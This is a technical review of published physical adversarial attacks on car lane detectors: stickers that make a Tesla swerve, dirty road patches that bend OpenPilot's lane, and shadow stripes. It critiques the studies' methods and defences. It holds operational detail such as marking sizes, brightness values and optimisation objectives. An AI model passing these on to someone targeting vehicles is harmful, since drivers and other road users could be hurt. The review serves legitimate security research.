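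With 30 particles, 87 queries amount to fewer than three rounds, and the first is random. The team did not report a comparison with purely random markings, so it isn't clear how much the swarm's movement rule contributed.

### The marking and the five scenes

One of the most effective markings was 1 cm wide and raised the brightness of the road by 12 on a scale from 0 to 255. The detector reported no lane in the original picture and a clear one after the change. A painted lane line is usually at least ten times as wide. The detector might respond to an even thinner marking, since 1 cm was also the narrowest width tested with the simpler method.

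On the same picture, the team tried one to five markings at angles of up to 30 degrees, repeating the search for each of 70 combinations. The number of markings made little consistent difference, but large angles lowered the score. For markings on the left, the average score was 466 with no rotation, rose to a high of 539 at 5 degrees, and fell to 268 at 30 degrees. An attacker who wants a sharp swerve therefore has to accept a weaker lane or a more visible marking. Scores for markings on the right were lower throughout, at 293 with no rotation.

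The team then ran the search on four more pictures from the car's camera.

| Scene | Ground | Other objects in view | Width | Added brightness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clean, bright | No | 1 cm | 12 | 579 |
| 2 | Clean, bright | Yes | 5 cm | 28 | 177 |
| 3 | Clean, dark | Yes | 3 cm | 12 | 315 |
| 4 | Clean, dark (underground garage) | No | 1 cm | 7 | 563 |
| 5 | Dirty, bright | Yes | 1 cm | 25 | 108 |

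Jing and colleagues attribute the high scores in scenes 1 and 4 to the clean ground, on which a small marking easily produces a lane. This is plausible because a faint line stands out more against a uniform surface. But they also describe the ground in scenes 2 and 3 as clean, though they later call it dirty in scene 2, and those scenes scored much lower. The presence of other objects fits the scores better. Both scenes without other objects scored above 560, and none of the rest exceeded 315. Five pictures are too few to separate the two explanations.

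Much of the variation in the scores also comes from dividing by the added brightness. Multiplying each score by that brightness gives the lane visibility per marked pixel, which is about 5,000 in scene 2 and 3,900 in scene 4. Scene 2 scored lower, despite its higher visibility per pixel, only because its marking needed four times as much added brightness.

### On the road

The search optimised a marking for one picture, but a moving car's camera captures it from a different distance in every frame. The team reproduced the best markings with white stickers on the ground and recorded the lane map as the car drove towards them. The detector detected the fake lane in both bright and dark conditions, and over a wide range of distances when the marking was straight.

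The stickers did not match the brightness increase found by the search, because the team could not control brightness precisely outdoors and used white material, which gives a strong contrast. The road test therefore shows that thin stickers can create a fake lane, but not that a brightness increase of 12 would be enough on a real road.

For the driving test, the team chose a crossroads, where the real lane lines stop, ran the search to find markings for that location, and put them down. The car drove in Autosteer at an average speed above 40 km/h, with nobody intervening. Just before the junction, it swerved to follow the fake lane, and the software then treated the line dividing the two directions of traffic as the right-hand edge of the car's lane. The car ended up 5.1 m off course, more than two and a half times its own width, and continued in the oncoming lane.

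Jing and colleagues state that at 40 km/h the car takes only 0.918 seconds to deviate by 5.1 m, less than the 1.20 to 1.35 seconds that a driver needs to react to something unexpected. They don't explain the 0.918 seconds, but it is correct if the car travels at 30 degrees to its lane throughout. The car covers 10.2 m in that time, and because the sine of 30 degrees is one half, it moves 5.1 m sideways.

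To move 5.1 m sideways in 0.918 seconds, a car that starts out parallel to its lane would need a sideways acceleration greater than gravity, which is beyond the grip of ordinary tyres. With a brisk turn at 3 m/s², the same deviation takes about 1.9 seconds. A driver who noticed the swerve at once could begin reacting before it ended, but the car would already be 2.1 to 2.7 m off course when they did. The car would therefore leave its lane more slowly than the 0.918-second figure implies, though the danger at a busy junction could still be serious.

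The driving result comes from one Model S running 2018 software, which was about three years old when the study appeared. The team does not say how many times it ran the test or how often the car stayed on course, so the attack's success rate is unknown. As in 2019, a specially modified car was needed only for the search, not for the attack itself.

Tesla confirmed to the team that the attack can change how a car behaves in Autosteer. It emphasised that drivers must pay full attention while using the feature, and mentioned no plan to fix the weakness. Jing and colleagues accept that a driver who knows about the attack and watches the road may spot the markings, but argue that people pay less attention when the car steers itself. They proposed several defences, such as rejecting lines that are too thin, but did not test them.

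### Heuristics and gradient estimates on other detectors

*PSO-Based Black-Box Lane Detection Adversarial Attack* (2024) also uses a particle swarm and reports that changing a single pixel can cause errors in lane detection models. "Errors" could mean anything from a slightly displaced line to a complete fake lane, and the abstract gives no success rate. Changing one pixel in a digital image also differs from adding a sticker, which has to work in many frames.

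The same abstract claims, again without figures, that heuristic searches are better than gradient-based ones for black-box attacks on lane detectors. *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks* provides a partial check. In it, Sato and Chen attacked four openly available detectors in simulated motorway driving. They adapted the fake-lane attack by describing a drawn line by its start point, end point and width, and replaced the particle swarm with a heuristic that samples more of the values that have scored well. For comparison, they designed a large grey patch on the road using NES gradient estimates, then did the same with exact gradients.

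The table gives the percentage of 40 scenarios in which the car moved more than 0.735 m in the intended direction within 2.5 seconds.

| Detector | Line, heuristic search | Patch, estimated gradients | Patch, exact gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 90 | 53 | 78 |
| SCNN | 58 | 43 | 78 |
| UltraFast | 83 | 50 | 75 |
| PolyLaneNet | 30 | 25 | 48 |

The heuristic line search beat the estimated gradients on all four detectors, which agrees with the 2024 claim. But the line search only had to find a few numbers describing a line, while the other attack had to find the pattern of a whole patch, and Sato and Chen suggest that their limits on the patch's appearance were too complex for NES. The drawn line also beat the patch optimised with exact gradients on two detectors, so some of its advantage must come from the line itself. A fair test would use both methods to place the same kind of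 line. Without that test, the claim is reasonable for markings with a few parameters and a score that is often zero, but unproven as a general rule.

Heuristic searches can also miss markings that work. When Sato and Chen counted a deviation in either direction as success, lines optimised on PolyLaneNet succeeded in 48 per cent of scenarios, which made PolyLaneNet look like the most robust of the four detectors. But lines optimised on LaneATT succeeded against PolyLaneNet in 90 per cent of scenarios.

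## Bending a detected lane: the dirty road patch study

The Tesla studies tried to make a lane line appear or disappear. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) left both lines in place and made the software detect a straight lane as curved. They attacked OpenPilot, whose code is public, so they had white-box access and exact gradients. They chose roads with ordinary lane markings, where such systems are meant to work, whereas the fake lanes that misled the Tesla were at junctions. Their perturbation, which they call a dirty road patch, is a rectangle that looks like repaired asphalt with pale stains.

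OpenPilot turns a camera image into steering in three stages. Twenty times a second, a neural network outputs the left and right lane lines and a predicted driving path, each as 192 points spaced 1 m apart. The software fits curves to these points and combines the curves into a desired driving path, roughly along the middle of the lane. A controller calculates the steering angle that best follows this path, and the last stage turns the steering wheel towards that angle in 100 small steps a second.

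### Why one frame achieves almost nothing

Each of those steps can turn the steering wheel by at most 0.25 degrees. Five steps fit into the 50 ms between two camera frames, so a successful attack on one frame turns the wheel by at most 1.25 degrees, even if the controller commands 90 degrees. Sato and colleagues calculate that at 45 mph this moves the car sideways by no more than 0.3 mm before the next frame.

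A rough calculation is consistent with this. In a car with 2.7 m between its axles, whose front wheels turn 1 degree for every 15 degrees at the steering wheel, the 1.25-degree turn of the steering wheel turns the front wheels by 0.00145 radians. The car then follows a curve of κ = 0.00145/2.7 = 0.00054 per metre. It travels s = 1.0 m before the next frame, moving sideways by κs²/2, or 0.27 mm, and changing its heading by only about 0.03 degrees. If the software then straightened the wheel and never corrected the heading, the car would drift less than 3 cm over the next 50 m.

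The effect is much larger if the patch fools the detector in every frame, because the steering angle builds up. If the wheel turns steadily at its limit of 25 degrees a second, the sideways movement grows with the cube of the time. The same car would move 0.09 mm in the first frame (rather than 0.27 mm, because the wheel turns gradually), 9 cm in half a second and 73 cm in one second, so it would move 8,000 times as far in twenty frames as in one.

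Sato and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the car moved 0.735 m sideways on a motorway, or 0.285 m on a narrower local road, within 2.5 seconds, their assumed reaction time for a driver. These distances bring a car from the centre of its lane to the lane line.

### Predicting what the deflected car will see

Once the car starts to turn, its camera sees the road from a new position and angle. The patch has to work in these later views, which depend on its effect in earlier frames. Testing every version of the patch on a real road would be impractical, since the optimisation can take thousands of rounds.

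Sato and colleagues simulated the drive instead. They started with a recording of a normal drive along the road and processed its frames in order.

1. Convert the recorded frame to a view from above and insert the patch at a fixed place on the road.
2. Shift and rotate this view to match the car's predicted position and heading, then convert it back to the camera's view.
3. Run OpenPilot on the resulting image to get a steering angle.
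4. Use a motion model to predict where the car will be at the next frame, and repeat.

A motion model is a set of equations that predicts a car's path from its speed and steering. The study uses the kinematic bicycle model, which treats each pair of wheels as a single wheel and ignores tyre slip. The procedure is a closed-loop test, meaning that the lane-detection model's output steers the vehicle and so changes the next images the model receives.

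After each simulated drive, the attack computes a gradient for every frame and keeps only the part that falls on the patch. It converts these gradients to the view from above and averages them, giving more weight to frames that show more of the patch. Without this weighting, the early frames, where the patch is distant, could dominate the average. The attack then updates the pattern and simulates the drive again, since the new pattern puts the car on a different path.

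### A lane-bending objective

The obvious quantity to optimise is the steering angle. But OpenPilot's controller solves an optimisation problem of its own for every frame, and Sato and colleagues found that gradients generally could not be computed through it. They used the slope of the desired driving path as a surrogate objective:

f = Σₜ Σ_d ρ′ₜ(d) + λ‖Ωₜ‖ₚ.

Here ρₜ(d) is the sideways position of the desired path at distance d ahead of the car in frame t, and ρ′ₜ(d) is its slope. The second term, weighted by λ, penalises visible stains. Sato and colleagues use f for attacks to one side and −f for the other. Negating all of f would reward brighter stains in one of the two cases, so presumably only the first term changes sign.

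The first term adds up the path's slope at every metre, which roughly equals the sideways distance between the near and far ends of the path. For example, a path that curves as ρ(d) = 0.002d² is 5 m to one side at a distance of 50 m. Its slope is 0.004d, and the sum of the slopes at every metre from 0 to 50 is 5.1. A straight path shifted 0.3 m to one side scores zero because its slope is zero everywhere. This suits the attack, since a car following the shifted path would move over by 0.3 m and then drive straight, while a bent path would keep it turning.

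The slope also has to be differentiable with respect to the image. The detector's points are differentiable, and a least-squares fit turns them into a curve by a fixed formula. If P is the list of sideways positions for one line, the curve's coefficients are (VᵀV)⁻¹VᵀP, where V depends only on the distances of the points. The coefficients therefore change in direct proportion to a point's sideways shift. Sato and colleagues averaged the coefficients of the left and right lines to get the desired path. This simplifies OpenPilot's method, which also includes the network's predicted driving path and weights both lines and the path by confidence.

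The search stops when the simulated car has moved far enough sideways, whatever the value of f.

### Limits on colour and brightness

The patch may only look like dirt. Every stain is a shade of grey, and the attack can brighten the asphalt-coloured base but never darken it. The brightness Δ added to a pixel must satisfy

Δ ≥ 0 and B + Δ < L,

where B is the brightness of the base and L that of the real lane lines. The stains therefore stay duller than the paint. Where the patch covers a lane line, the attack redraws the line exactly as it was, although leaving it out would make the attack easier. In the main tests only half of the patch's pixels could change.

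These rules limit the perturbation's size in all three of the usual ways. The brightness cap works like an L-infinity limit, the cap on the share of pixels that can change works like an L0 limit, and the penalty in the main tests used the L2 norm. But the patches were 5.4 m wide and 24 to 36 m long, so the perturbation is inconspicuous rather than small.

### How this differs from expectation over transformation

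The standard way to make a perturbation work from many viewpoints is expectation over transformation, which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced for image classifiers. Their attack raises the confidence in a wrong label y, averaged over a range of views chosen in advance:

maximise E[ log P(y | v(x′)) − λ‖LAB(v(x′)) − LAB(v(x))‖₂ ],

where x is the original, x′ the altered version, v a randomly drawn transformation such as a rotation or a change of lighting, and E the average over such draws. LAB is a colour space in which distances roughly match the differences people see. At each step the attack draws new transformations and averages their gradients.

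On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the classifier gave the chosen wrong label for 96.4 per cent of randomly transformed views. For 200 textures on computer models of solid objects, the figure was 83.4 per cent. Athalye and colleagues also 3D-printed a turtle, which the classifier labelled "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs. Covering a wider range of views generally requires a larger perturbation, because one pattern has to work in all of them.

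Unlike the viewpoint on a turtle, a car's viewpoint depends on the lane detector's output. If a patch steers the car to the left, the later frames all come from the left of the original path, and a pattern that also works from the right wastes part of its limited brightness. The motion model lets the attack concentrate on the views that will occur. The attack still adds random errors to the car's predicted position and heading, and blurs the patch, which amounts to expectation over transformation within a narrow range around the predicted path.

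Sato and colleagues compared their own attack with two others on OpenPilot. One kept the lane-bending objective but applied expectation over transformation to a single frame. The other was a single solid white line across the same area, for which they tried every combination of start and end points at 20 cm intervals. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which each attack succeeded.

| Length of patch area | 12 m | 18 m | 24 m | 36 m |
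|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch with motion model | 66 | 83 | 91 | 100 |
| Patch with expectation over transformation | 0 | 9 | 21 | 50 |
| Drawn line | 3 | 14 | 31 | 54 |

The motion model clearly helped, but the comparison put the alternative at a disadvantage. The alternative's transformations shifted the view by at most 0.735 m, while a car covers 20 m or more in the second that the attack needs. Sampling views along the whole approach would have made the comparison fairer. The results for drawn lines also give context for the Tesla studies, since a short painted line had almost no effect on OpenPilot where real lane lines were present.

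### Results on recorded drives

The main test used 40 ten-second recordings from a Toyota RAV4 in California, half on motorways and half on local roads. For each recording, Sato and colleagues tried to steer the car to the left and to the right, which gave 80 scenarios. They repeated the test with three penalties on the patch's visibility.

| Penalty λ | Success rate | Average time to success | Average change per pixel (scale 0 to 1) |
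|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 97.5% | 0.903 s | 0.018 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0.887 s | 0.033 |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 0.886 s | 0.071 |

The faintest pattern tested failed in only 2 of the 80 scenarios. With stains four times as strong, the attack also succeeded in those two but was less than 0.02 seconds faster, so an even fainter pattern would probably have worked in most cases. Sato and colleagues did not look for the minimum strength needed.

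The patches could hardly have worked faster, because the steering limit sets a minimum time for moving the car sideways. For the example car, that minimum is about 0.79 seconds to move 0.735 m at 65 mph and about 0.73 seconds to move 0.285 m at 45 mph. If the recorded roads had similar speeds, the patches kept the steering wheel turning near its limit almost from the start. At 65 mph this would need a sideways acceleration of about 7 m/s² by the end, which is close to the most that ordinary tyres can grip. A motion model that ignores tyre slip probably makes the car turn too sharply.

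The same motion model helped design the patches, so the success rates partly depend on its accuracy. To check this, Sato and colleagues added random errors to the car's position at every control step. The patches still succeeded in 95 per cent of scenarios when the car was typically a metre from its predicted position. The researchers also started the car from 27 positions, some almost at the edge of the lane, and the success rate never fell below 88 per cent.

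All the average times are well below the assumed reaction time of 2.5 seconds, which comes from a California handbook for commercial drivers. The handbook allows 1.75 seconds to perceive a hazard and at least 0.75 to act. Jing and colleagues used a reaction time about half as long, but 0.9 seconds is shorter than that too. A driver who reacts only after the car begins to swerve would therefore be too late to keep it off the line.

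A driver could also take over on seeing the patch. In an online survey, Sato and colleagues showed 100 people still images of the approach and asked whether they would take over. Even for the most visible pattern, fewer than 25 per cent said they would do so before the patch began to affect the steering. For the two fainter patterns, fewer than 15 per cent said they would take over by 2.5 seconds before the car reached the line, about the same as for a clean patch. Still images are a weak substitute for driving, and the survey excluded anyone who would have taken over on the unaltered road.

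The attack depends on knowing the network. It succeeded in at least 90 per cent of scenarios on each of three OpenPilot versions when Sato and colleagues designed the patch for that version. Patches designed for one version worked on another 63 per cent of the time on average.

### A paper road, a simulator and a real car

Sato and colleagues never put a full-size patch on a road. They tested the parts of the attack separately.

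To test the attack through a real camera, the researchers printed a road and a patch at one-twelfth scale and pointed OpenPilot's dashcam at them. The optimisation had predicted a steering angle of 23.4 degrees to the left, and the software produced 24.5, compared with 0.9 degrees to the right without the patch. The angle with the patch stayed above 20 degrees under 12 lighting conditions. The brightest was 1,210 lux, which corresponds to an overcast midday, while direct sunlight can exceed 100,000 lux. The camera did not move, so the test covered the detector's response to a printed pattern but not to a sequence of frames from a moving car.

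To test the attack on a moving car, the researchers connected OpenPilot to LGSVL, a simulator that draws the scene and models the contact between tyres and road. In one scene the car drove at 65 mph beside a concrete barrier, and in the other it drove at 45 mph towards a truck in the opposite lane. The patch was 70 m long. The car crashed in every run, from all 18 starting positions, hitting the barrier after 0.97 seconds on average and the truck after 1.36. The study describes ten runs per position, which would make 180 per scene, but its results table lists 100. Without the patch, the car's average deviation was at most about 2 cm. These simulations are the strongest evidence for the attack as a whole because the simulator did not rely on the motion model used to design the patch.

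The trials with a real car tested only how the car responded to corrupted lane detection. Sato and colleagues installed OpenPilot in a 2019 Toyota Camry, placed cardboard boxes just outside its lane and drove at about 28 mph. Instead of putting a printed patch on the road, they replaced the lane detector's output with a sequence recorded during an attack in the simulator. The car hit the boxes in all ten trials with the injected sequence and in none of the ten without it.

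These trials show that the controller and the car's steering will follow a false lane into an obstacle. The recorded sequence stayed the same whatever the camera saw, so the trials couldn't test whether a patch would produce the false lane or keep producing it as the car turned. The Camry's automatic emergency braking did not activate in any trial, and its collision warning sounded in five, on average 0.46 seconds before impact. Cardboard reflects radar poorly, so the braking system might have responded differently to a metal barrier. Sato and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the complete attack on a real vehicle, citing safety and the lack of a private test track.

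Later work on OpenPilot used the same simulator to test a defence based on the network's uncertainty. *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* (2021) reports that the defence reduced the sideways movement by 55 to 91 per cent. *AD$^2$* (2026) reports that closed-loop tests were still rare for a different kind of system, in which one network goes from camera images to driving decisions.

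### Four detector designs

The original study covered only OpenPilot's networks. In *On Robustness of Lane Detection Models to Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, Sato and Chen used patches and drawn lines to attack four detectors, each with a different design.

- SCNN scores every pixel for belonging to a lane line, as Tesla's detector did.
- UltraFast picks at most one position per line in each row of the image.
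- PolyLaneNet outputs the coefficients of a curve directly. OpenPilot's detector belongs to the same family.
- LaneATT starts from a set of straight candidate lines, called anchors, and adjusts them.

The lane-bending objective needs lines in a view from above, but these detectors output them in the camera's view. Sato and Chen instead used the average horizontal position of all detected lines, weighted by confidence, and pushed it left or right. Shifting the lines sideways can raise this objective without bending the lane, so the objective may be a less direct guide to steering.

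The table combines three tests of the patch with exact gradients. Accuracy is the share of lane points that the detector places within 20 pixels of the correct position, measured on 30 video clips, each attacked in both directions. "Deflected" is the percentage of 40 simulated motorway scenarios in which the car moved more than 0.735 m to either side. The deviations come from *Towards Driving-Oriented Metric for Lane Detection Models* (Sato and Chen, 2022), which measured how far the car strayed from the lane centre within one second, averaged over 100 scenarios.

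| Detector | Accuracy, no patch | Accuracy, patch | Deflected | Deviation, no patch | Deviation, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 94% | 51% | 98% | 0.21 m | 0.72 m |
| SCNN | 89% | 58% | 98% | 0.21 m | 0.48 m |
| UltraFast | 87% | 36% | 90% | 0.18 m | 0.58 m |
| PolyLaneNet | 72% | 53% | 78% | 0.20 m | 0.38 m |

PolyLaneNet had the lowest accuracy without a patch but kept the car closest to its path with one. LaneATT was the reverse. Accuracy can mislead in this way because it treats all errors beyond 20 pixels alike. A line that is parallel to the real one but 25 pixels off scores badly, even though it steers the car almost correctly. A line that bends away in the distance can still have many points within 20 pixels of the real one and turn the car.

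Sato and Chen go further and argue that improving accuracy may have made detectors worse for driving. They base this on a negative correlation between accuracy and deviation in normal driving, which was −0.57 or stronger for each detector. But deviation is an error, so a useful accuracy score should correlate negatively with it. Their results under attack support the argument better, because the correlation there was weak, between −0.27 and 0.08, and accuracy predicted little about how far the car would deviate.

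The table's ranking of the designs is also less certain than it looks. The detectors were trained on a different set of road images, and even without an attack, the simulated car strayed more than 0.735 m from the human driver's path in 30 per cent of scenarios with SCNN, 25 per cent with UltraFast, 20 per cent with LaneATT and 5 per cent with PolyLaneNet. PolyLaneNet also tends to output straight lines because most of the lanes in its training data were straight. This helps against a patch designed to bend the detected lane on a straight motorway, but could be a weakness on a real curve.

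As with drawn lines, the search on PolyLaneNet missed patches that work, even though it used exact gradients. Patches designed on LaneATT deflected the car in 88 per cent of scenarios when PolyLaneNet was steering, compared with 78 per cent for patches designed on PolyLaneNet itself.

In *WIP*, a 2022 workshop version of the comparison, Sato and Chen give some credit to Tesla's and OpenPilot's choice of designs, because per-pixel and curve-based detectors resisted drawn lines better than the other two. The comparison used only one network per design, though, so it can't separate the effect of the design from that of the particular network. OpenPilot's detector is curve-based, like PolyLaneNet, yet the original patches deflected it in at least 78 of 80 scenarios.

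## Bright patterns in shadow: a genetic search

The dirty road patch imitates stains on asphalt, and the Tesla markings imitate paint. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues used sunlight instead in *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack*, first posted in 2024 and revised in 2026. When an object with openings shades a road, the light that passes through leaves bright shapes, which they call negative shadows, inside the shadow. A lane detector may report a long, narrow negative shadow as a lane line.

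They tested three public detectors of different designs. TwinLiteNet labels pixels, HybridNets detects lanes alongside other driving tasks, and CLRerNet adjusts a set of candidate lines. All the test roads also had real lane lines.

### Selection, crossover and mutation

Four numbers describe each shape: its width, length, distance from the real lane line and angle to that line. With so few parameters, an attacker can try a grid of values. The 2024 version, *Discovering New Shadow Patterns for Black-Box Attacks on Lane Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Domeke and colleagues), tried a grid of 7,979 shapes on four images in a little over three hours.

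The revision uses a genetic algorithm, which works on a population of candidates, as the one-pixel attack does.

1. Draw N random shapes within set limits.
2. Brighten each shape in a view of the road from above, convert the result to the driver's view, and run all three detectors on it.
3. Calculate each shape's fitness, the score that the search tries to raise.
4. Select the fitter half of the population.
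5. Produce new shapes from these by crossover and mutation, and repeat from step 2.

In its simplest form, crossover creates a child by taking each number from one of two parents. Suppose one parent is 10 cm wide and 30 m long, 50 cm from the lane line at an angle of 2 degrees, and the other is 20 cm wide and 15 m long, 20 cm from the line at 8 degrees. A child could inherit the first parent's width and length and the second's distance and angle. Mutation then makes a small random change, such as turning 8 degrees into 7. Without mutation, this form of crossover could only recombine the values in the first random population, whereas the particle swarm's update produces new values in every round.

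The fitness is

f = ½ · mean(γ) + ½ · mean(δ),

with both means taken over the three detectors. For each detector, γ is the share of the shape's pixels that it labels as lane, and δ is 1 if it reports the shape as a line and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose one shape has overlaps of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1 and fools two detectors, which gives a fitness of 0.53. Another has overlaps of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3 but fools all three, and scores 0.68. The search therefore favours shapes that work on several designs. The overlap also gives partial credit to a shape that a detector labels only in part, so there is less of the flat region that hampered the search for Tesla markings.

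All three detectors were vulnerable to shapes about as wide as a lane line, more than 10 m long and within 15 degrees of the line's direction. Narrow shapes often failed to fool the detectors when the contrast with the shaded road was low. The reported geometry isn't entirely consistent. The search is supposed to keep each shape within one lane, but the main shape in the later tests is 30 m long at 8 degrees, so its far end would be about 4.2 m to the side, more than the width of an ordinary lane.

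In a separate test of 2,000 shapes at the highest contrast, only 403 fooled TwinLiteNet, 263 CLRerNet and 211 HybridNets. If these shapes were typical of random ones, a random population of 30 would very probably include one that fools HybridNets. An attacker would hardly need a genetic algorithm to find it, though finding a shape that fools all three detectors is harder. The evaluation does not compare the genetic search with random sampling or with the earlier grid.

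### A large change that looks ordinary

This perturbation is large in every pixel norm. In the main search, the shapes are 25 points lighter than their surroundings on a lightness scale that normally runs from 0 to 100. This difference is roughly eight times the L-infinity limit of 8/255 common in tests on photographs. A stripe 12 cm wide that runs from 5 m to 35 m ahead covers about 3,300 pixels under the pinhole model, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a camera 1.4 m above the road. Its L2 norm in a greyscale image is about 14.

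The fitness function does not penalise size, so the search does not minimise any of these numbers. The attacker instead needs to keep the risk of a driver becoming suspicious low, and relies on patches of sunlight being common on roads. "Small perturbation" therefore has a different meaning here than in the example of the whale image classified as a turtle. No norm measures suspicion, so evidence about it has to come from people.

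*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* makes a similar distinction for lane lines projected onto a test track.

The 2026 paper argues that the projected lines "exploit the model's intended functionality rather than its vulnerabilities". A detector that reports a pale stripe as a lane line is doing roughly what it was trained to do.

### Simulated drives

For the driving tests, MohajerAnsari and colleagues connected OpenPilot to CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The search had queried only the other three detectors, so these tests also show that the patterns transfer to OpenPilot.

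OpenPilot misidentified a single stripe as a lane line, but then fell back on the kerb or the real line and drove on safely, so the researchers added a second, parallel stripe. The software then identified the space between the two as the lane.

The tests covered three scenarios: the car misses a left turn, drifts into oncoming traffic, or leaves the road on the right. The table shows at how many of five speeds between 10 and 60 mph each attack succeeded in the 2024 version.

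| Stripe length | Missed turn | Oncoming lane | Off the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 m | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 m | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| 40 m | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 50 m | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 60 m | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 70 m | 5 | 5 | 4 |

In the abstract's "violation rates of up to 100%", a rate of 100 per cent means that the attack worked at all five speeds for one scenario and length. The results list a single outcome for each combination.

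The two versions also differ on the stripe length required. In the 2024 version, the average success rate reached 93.33 per cent, or 14 of 15 combinations, with 70 m stripes. The revision reports the same rate at 35 m with the same version of OpenPilot, and its account of the simulations does not explain the change. Longer stripes worked better in both versions, but the length at which the attack becomes reliable is uncertain.

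### A miniature road and a real car

The next test used a Comma 3X, a device that runs OpenPilot in real cars, on a model road 165 cm long, with a lamp as the sun. The device first detected the real lines, then detected the bright stripes in their place, one after the other. The switch began after 63.5 cm with stripes at 40 lux and after 10 cm with stripes at 757 lux, so brighter stripes took effect sooner. The researchers repeated the test "multiple times" but do not say how many.

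They moved the device by hand, using magnets, so its steering commands did not affect what the camera saw next. The model was also out of proportion, at about one-eighth scale across the road and one-thirtieth along it.

For the full-size test, the team installed the Comma 3X in a 2022 Honda Civic and drove it in a closed area at 10 a.m. in winter. Sunlight cast two stripes about 18.5 m long on the ground. OpenPilot detected first one and then the other as a lane line, and steered the car into cardboard barriers. Unlike Sato and colleagues' trials with the Camry, this test covered the whole process, from the pattern on the ground through the camera to the steering.

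It is still weak evidence about ordinary roads. The two painted lines were only 1.6 m apart, less than half the width of a typical lane and narrower than the car. The account of the test doesn't report the speed, the number of trials or any comparison run without the stripes. The result also fits poorly with the 2024 simulations of the same scenario, in which no stripe shorter than 50 m took the car off the road. The narrow lane may have made the attack easier in the real test.

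### What 60 people noticed

To measure suspicion, the researchers showed simulated driving videos to 60 licensed drivers, 88 per cent of them under 28. They told them the study was about weather and asked them to press a key whenever something seemed abnormal. Participants missed the pattern in 80 per cent of trials on a clear day and in 85 per cent on a wet road under a bright overcast sky.

The abstract reports 83.6 per cent, but these two figures average 82.5. Including the 86 per cent who pressed nothing in the clear video without an attack raises the average to 83.7, so the abstract's figure may include people who correctly saw nothing wrong.

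On a clear day, 20 per cent of participants raised an alert with the pattern present, compared with 14 per cent for the control video without it. With 60 people, the gap of six percentage points could easily be due to chance, but the study is also too small to rule out a real gap two or three times as large. The overcast result is weak evidence about the attack, because thick cloud would block the direct sunlight that creates the stripes.

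The videos also showed a car moving at only 5 to 6 mph with no other traffic. Viewers had longer to notice the stripes than they would at normal speed, but they were watching a screen, not supervising a car. The simulator's own driving software controlled the car, so the study tested whether people notice the pattern, not how they react when the car starts following it.

### When the sun allows it

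The 2024 version assumed that an attacker could act at any time between sunrise and sunset. The revision checks this against five years of sunlight records from five US locations, counting the five-minute intervals with strong direct sun and a shadow at least 25 m long. Depending on the location, the median across road directions was 2.2 to 4.1 per cent of daylight for the lower of two mounting heights and 9.4 to 17.3 per cent for the higher. With twelve hours of daylight, the full range is about 16 minutes to two hours a day.

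These figures assume a suitable site beside the road, and they don't include the chance that the attack then works. The stripes also move with the sun, so a pattern won't stay lined up with the lane.

### Is shadow removal the cause?

MohajerAnsari and colleagues attribute the effect to a processing step that removes shadows before lane detection. They argue that this step identifies shadows by brightness, so it leaves bright areas inside a shadow in place, and the detector then misclassifies them as lane paint.

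To test this, the researchers reduced the contrast inside the shapes that had fooled each detector in the set of 2,000. The false line disappeared in 99.3 per cent of cases for TwinLiteNet, 99.1 per cent for HybridNets and 84.4 per cent for CLRerNet. The same adjustment to a similar area of road elsewhere in the image removed it in only 18.1, 4.3 and 1.5 per cent of cases respectively.

This shows that the detectors respond to the bright stripe, but not that shadow removal is the cause. Any detector that looks for pale lines would stop detecting a stripe if it faded enough, whether or not the detector removed shadows. The researchers acknowledge that the results "do not isolate a specific shadow-removal implementation". A direct test would run the same detector with and without shadow removal, or place an equally bright stripe on a road in full sun.

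As described, the search brightens the stripe and leaves the rest of the image unchanged, so it adds no shadow. Unless the original images were already in shade, a simpler explanation is that the detectors were reacting to a pale stripe on a road, much as Tesla's detector did in 2021.

Projected light can have the same effect. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Nassi and colleagues (2020) tested a Tesla Model X and the Mobileye 630 PRO, a commercial driver-assistance system, with projected images they call phantoms. Power Systems Design's *Researchers Fool Autonomous Vehicles with Phantom Images* reports that lane markers projected from a drone guided the Tesla's autopilot into the opposite lane. Ben Nassi attributed the results to the detectors not having been trained to tell real objects from fake ones, an explanation that does not involve shadow removal. His team proposed a second model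 that examines an object's context, surface and reflected light. The preprint's abstract reports that this model separated phantoms from real objects with an AUC of 0.99, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance.

Misleading light also occurs without an attacker. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions*, simulated the shadows of fences, railings, wires and streetlights, including the bright lines that sunlight casts through railings. The simulated shadows lowered the accuracy of seven lane detectors by 7.2 percentage points on average. That figure includes both dark shadows and bright lines, so it doesn't measure the negative-shadow effect alone.

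### Filters and tracking

MohajerAnsari and colleagues tested defences on images in which the attack had already succeeded, and counted how often the false line disappeared.

| Defence | False lines removed |
|---|---|
| Gaussian noise or median blur | Close to 0% |
| Fewer brightness levels (4 to 5 bits per channel) | About 10 to 18% |
| JPEG compression, quality 30 or above | Typically below 25% |
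| JPEG compression, quality 1 | About 39 to 45% |
| Tracking across frames | 58.5 to 68.0% |

The first four rows describe image preprocessing. Noise and blur can disrupt a perturbation that depends on fine detail, but a stripe many metres long survives them. *Securing the Lane* (2025) found that Gaussian noise significantly reduced the success of patch attacks on lane detectors, which fits this explanation. JPEG compression at quality 1 helped more, but it visibly degrades the whole image and would probably interfere with normal lane keeping.

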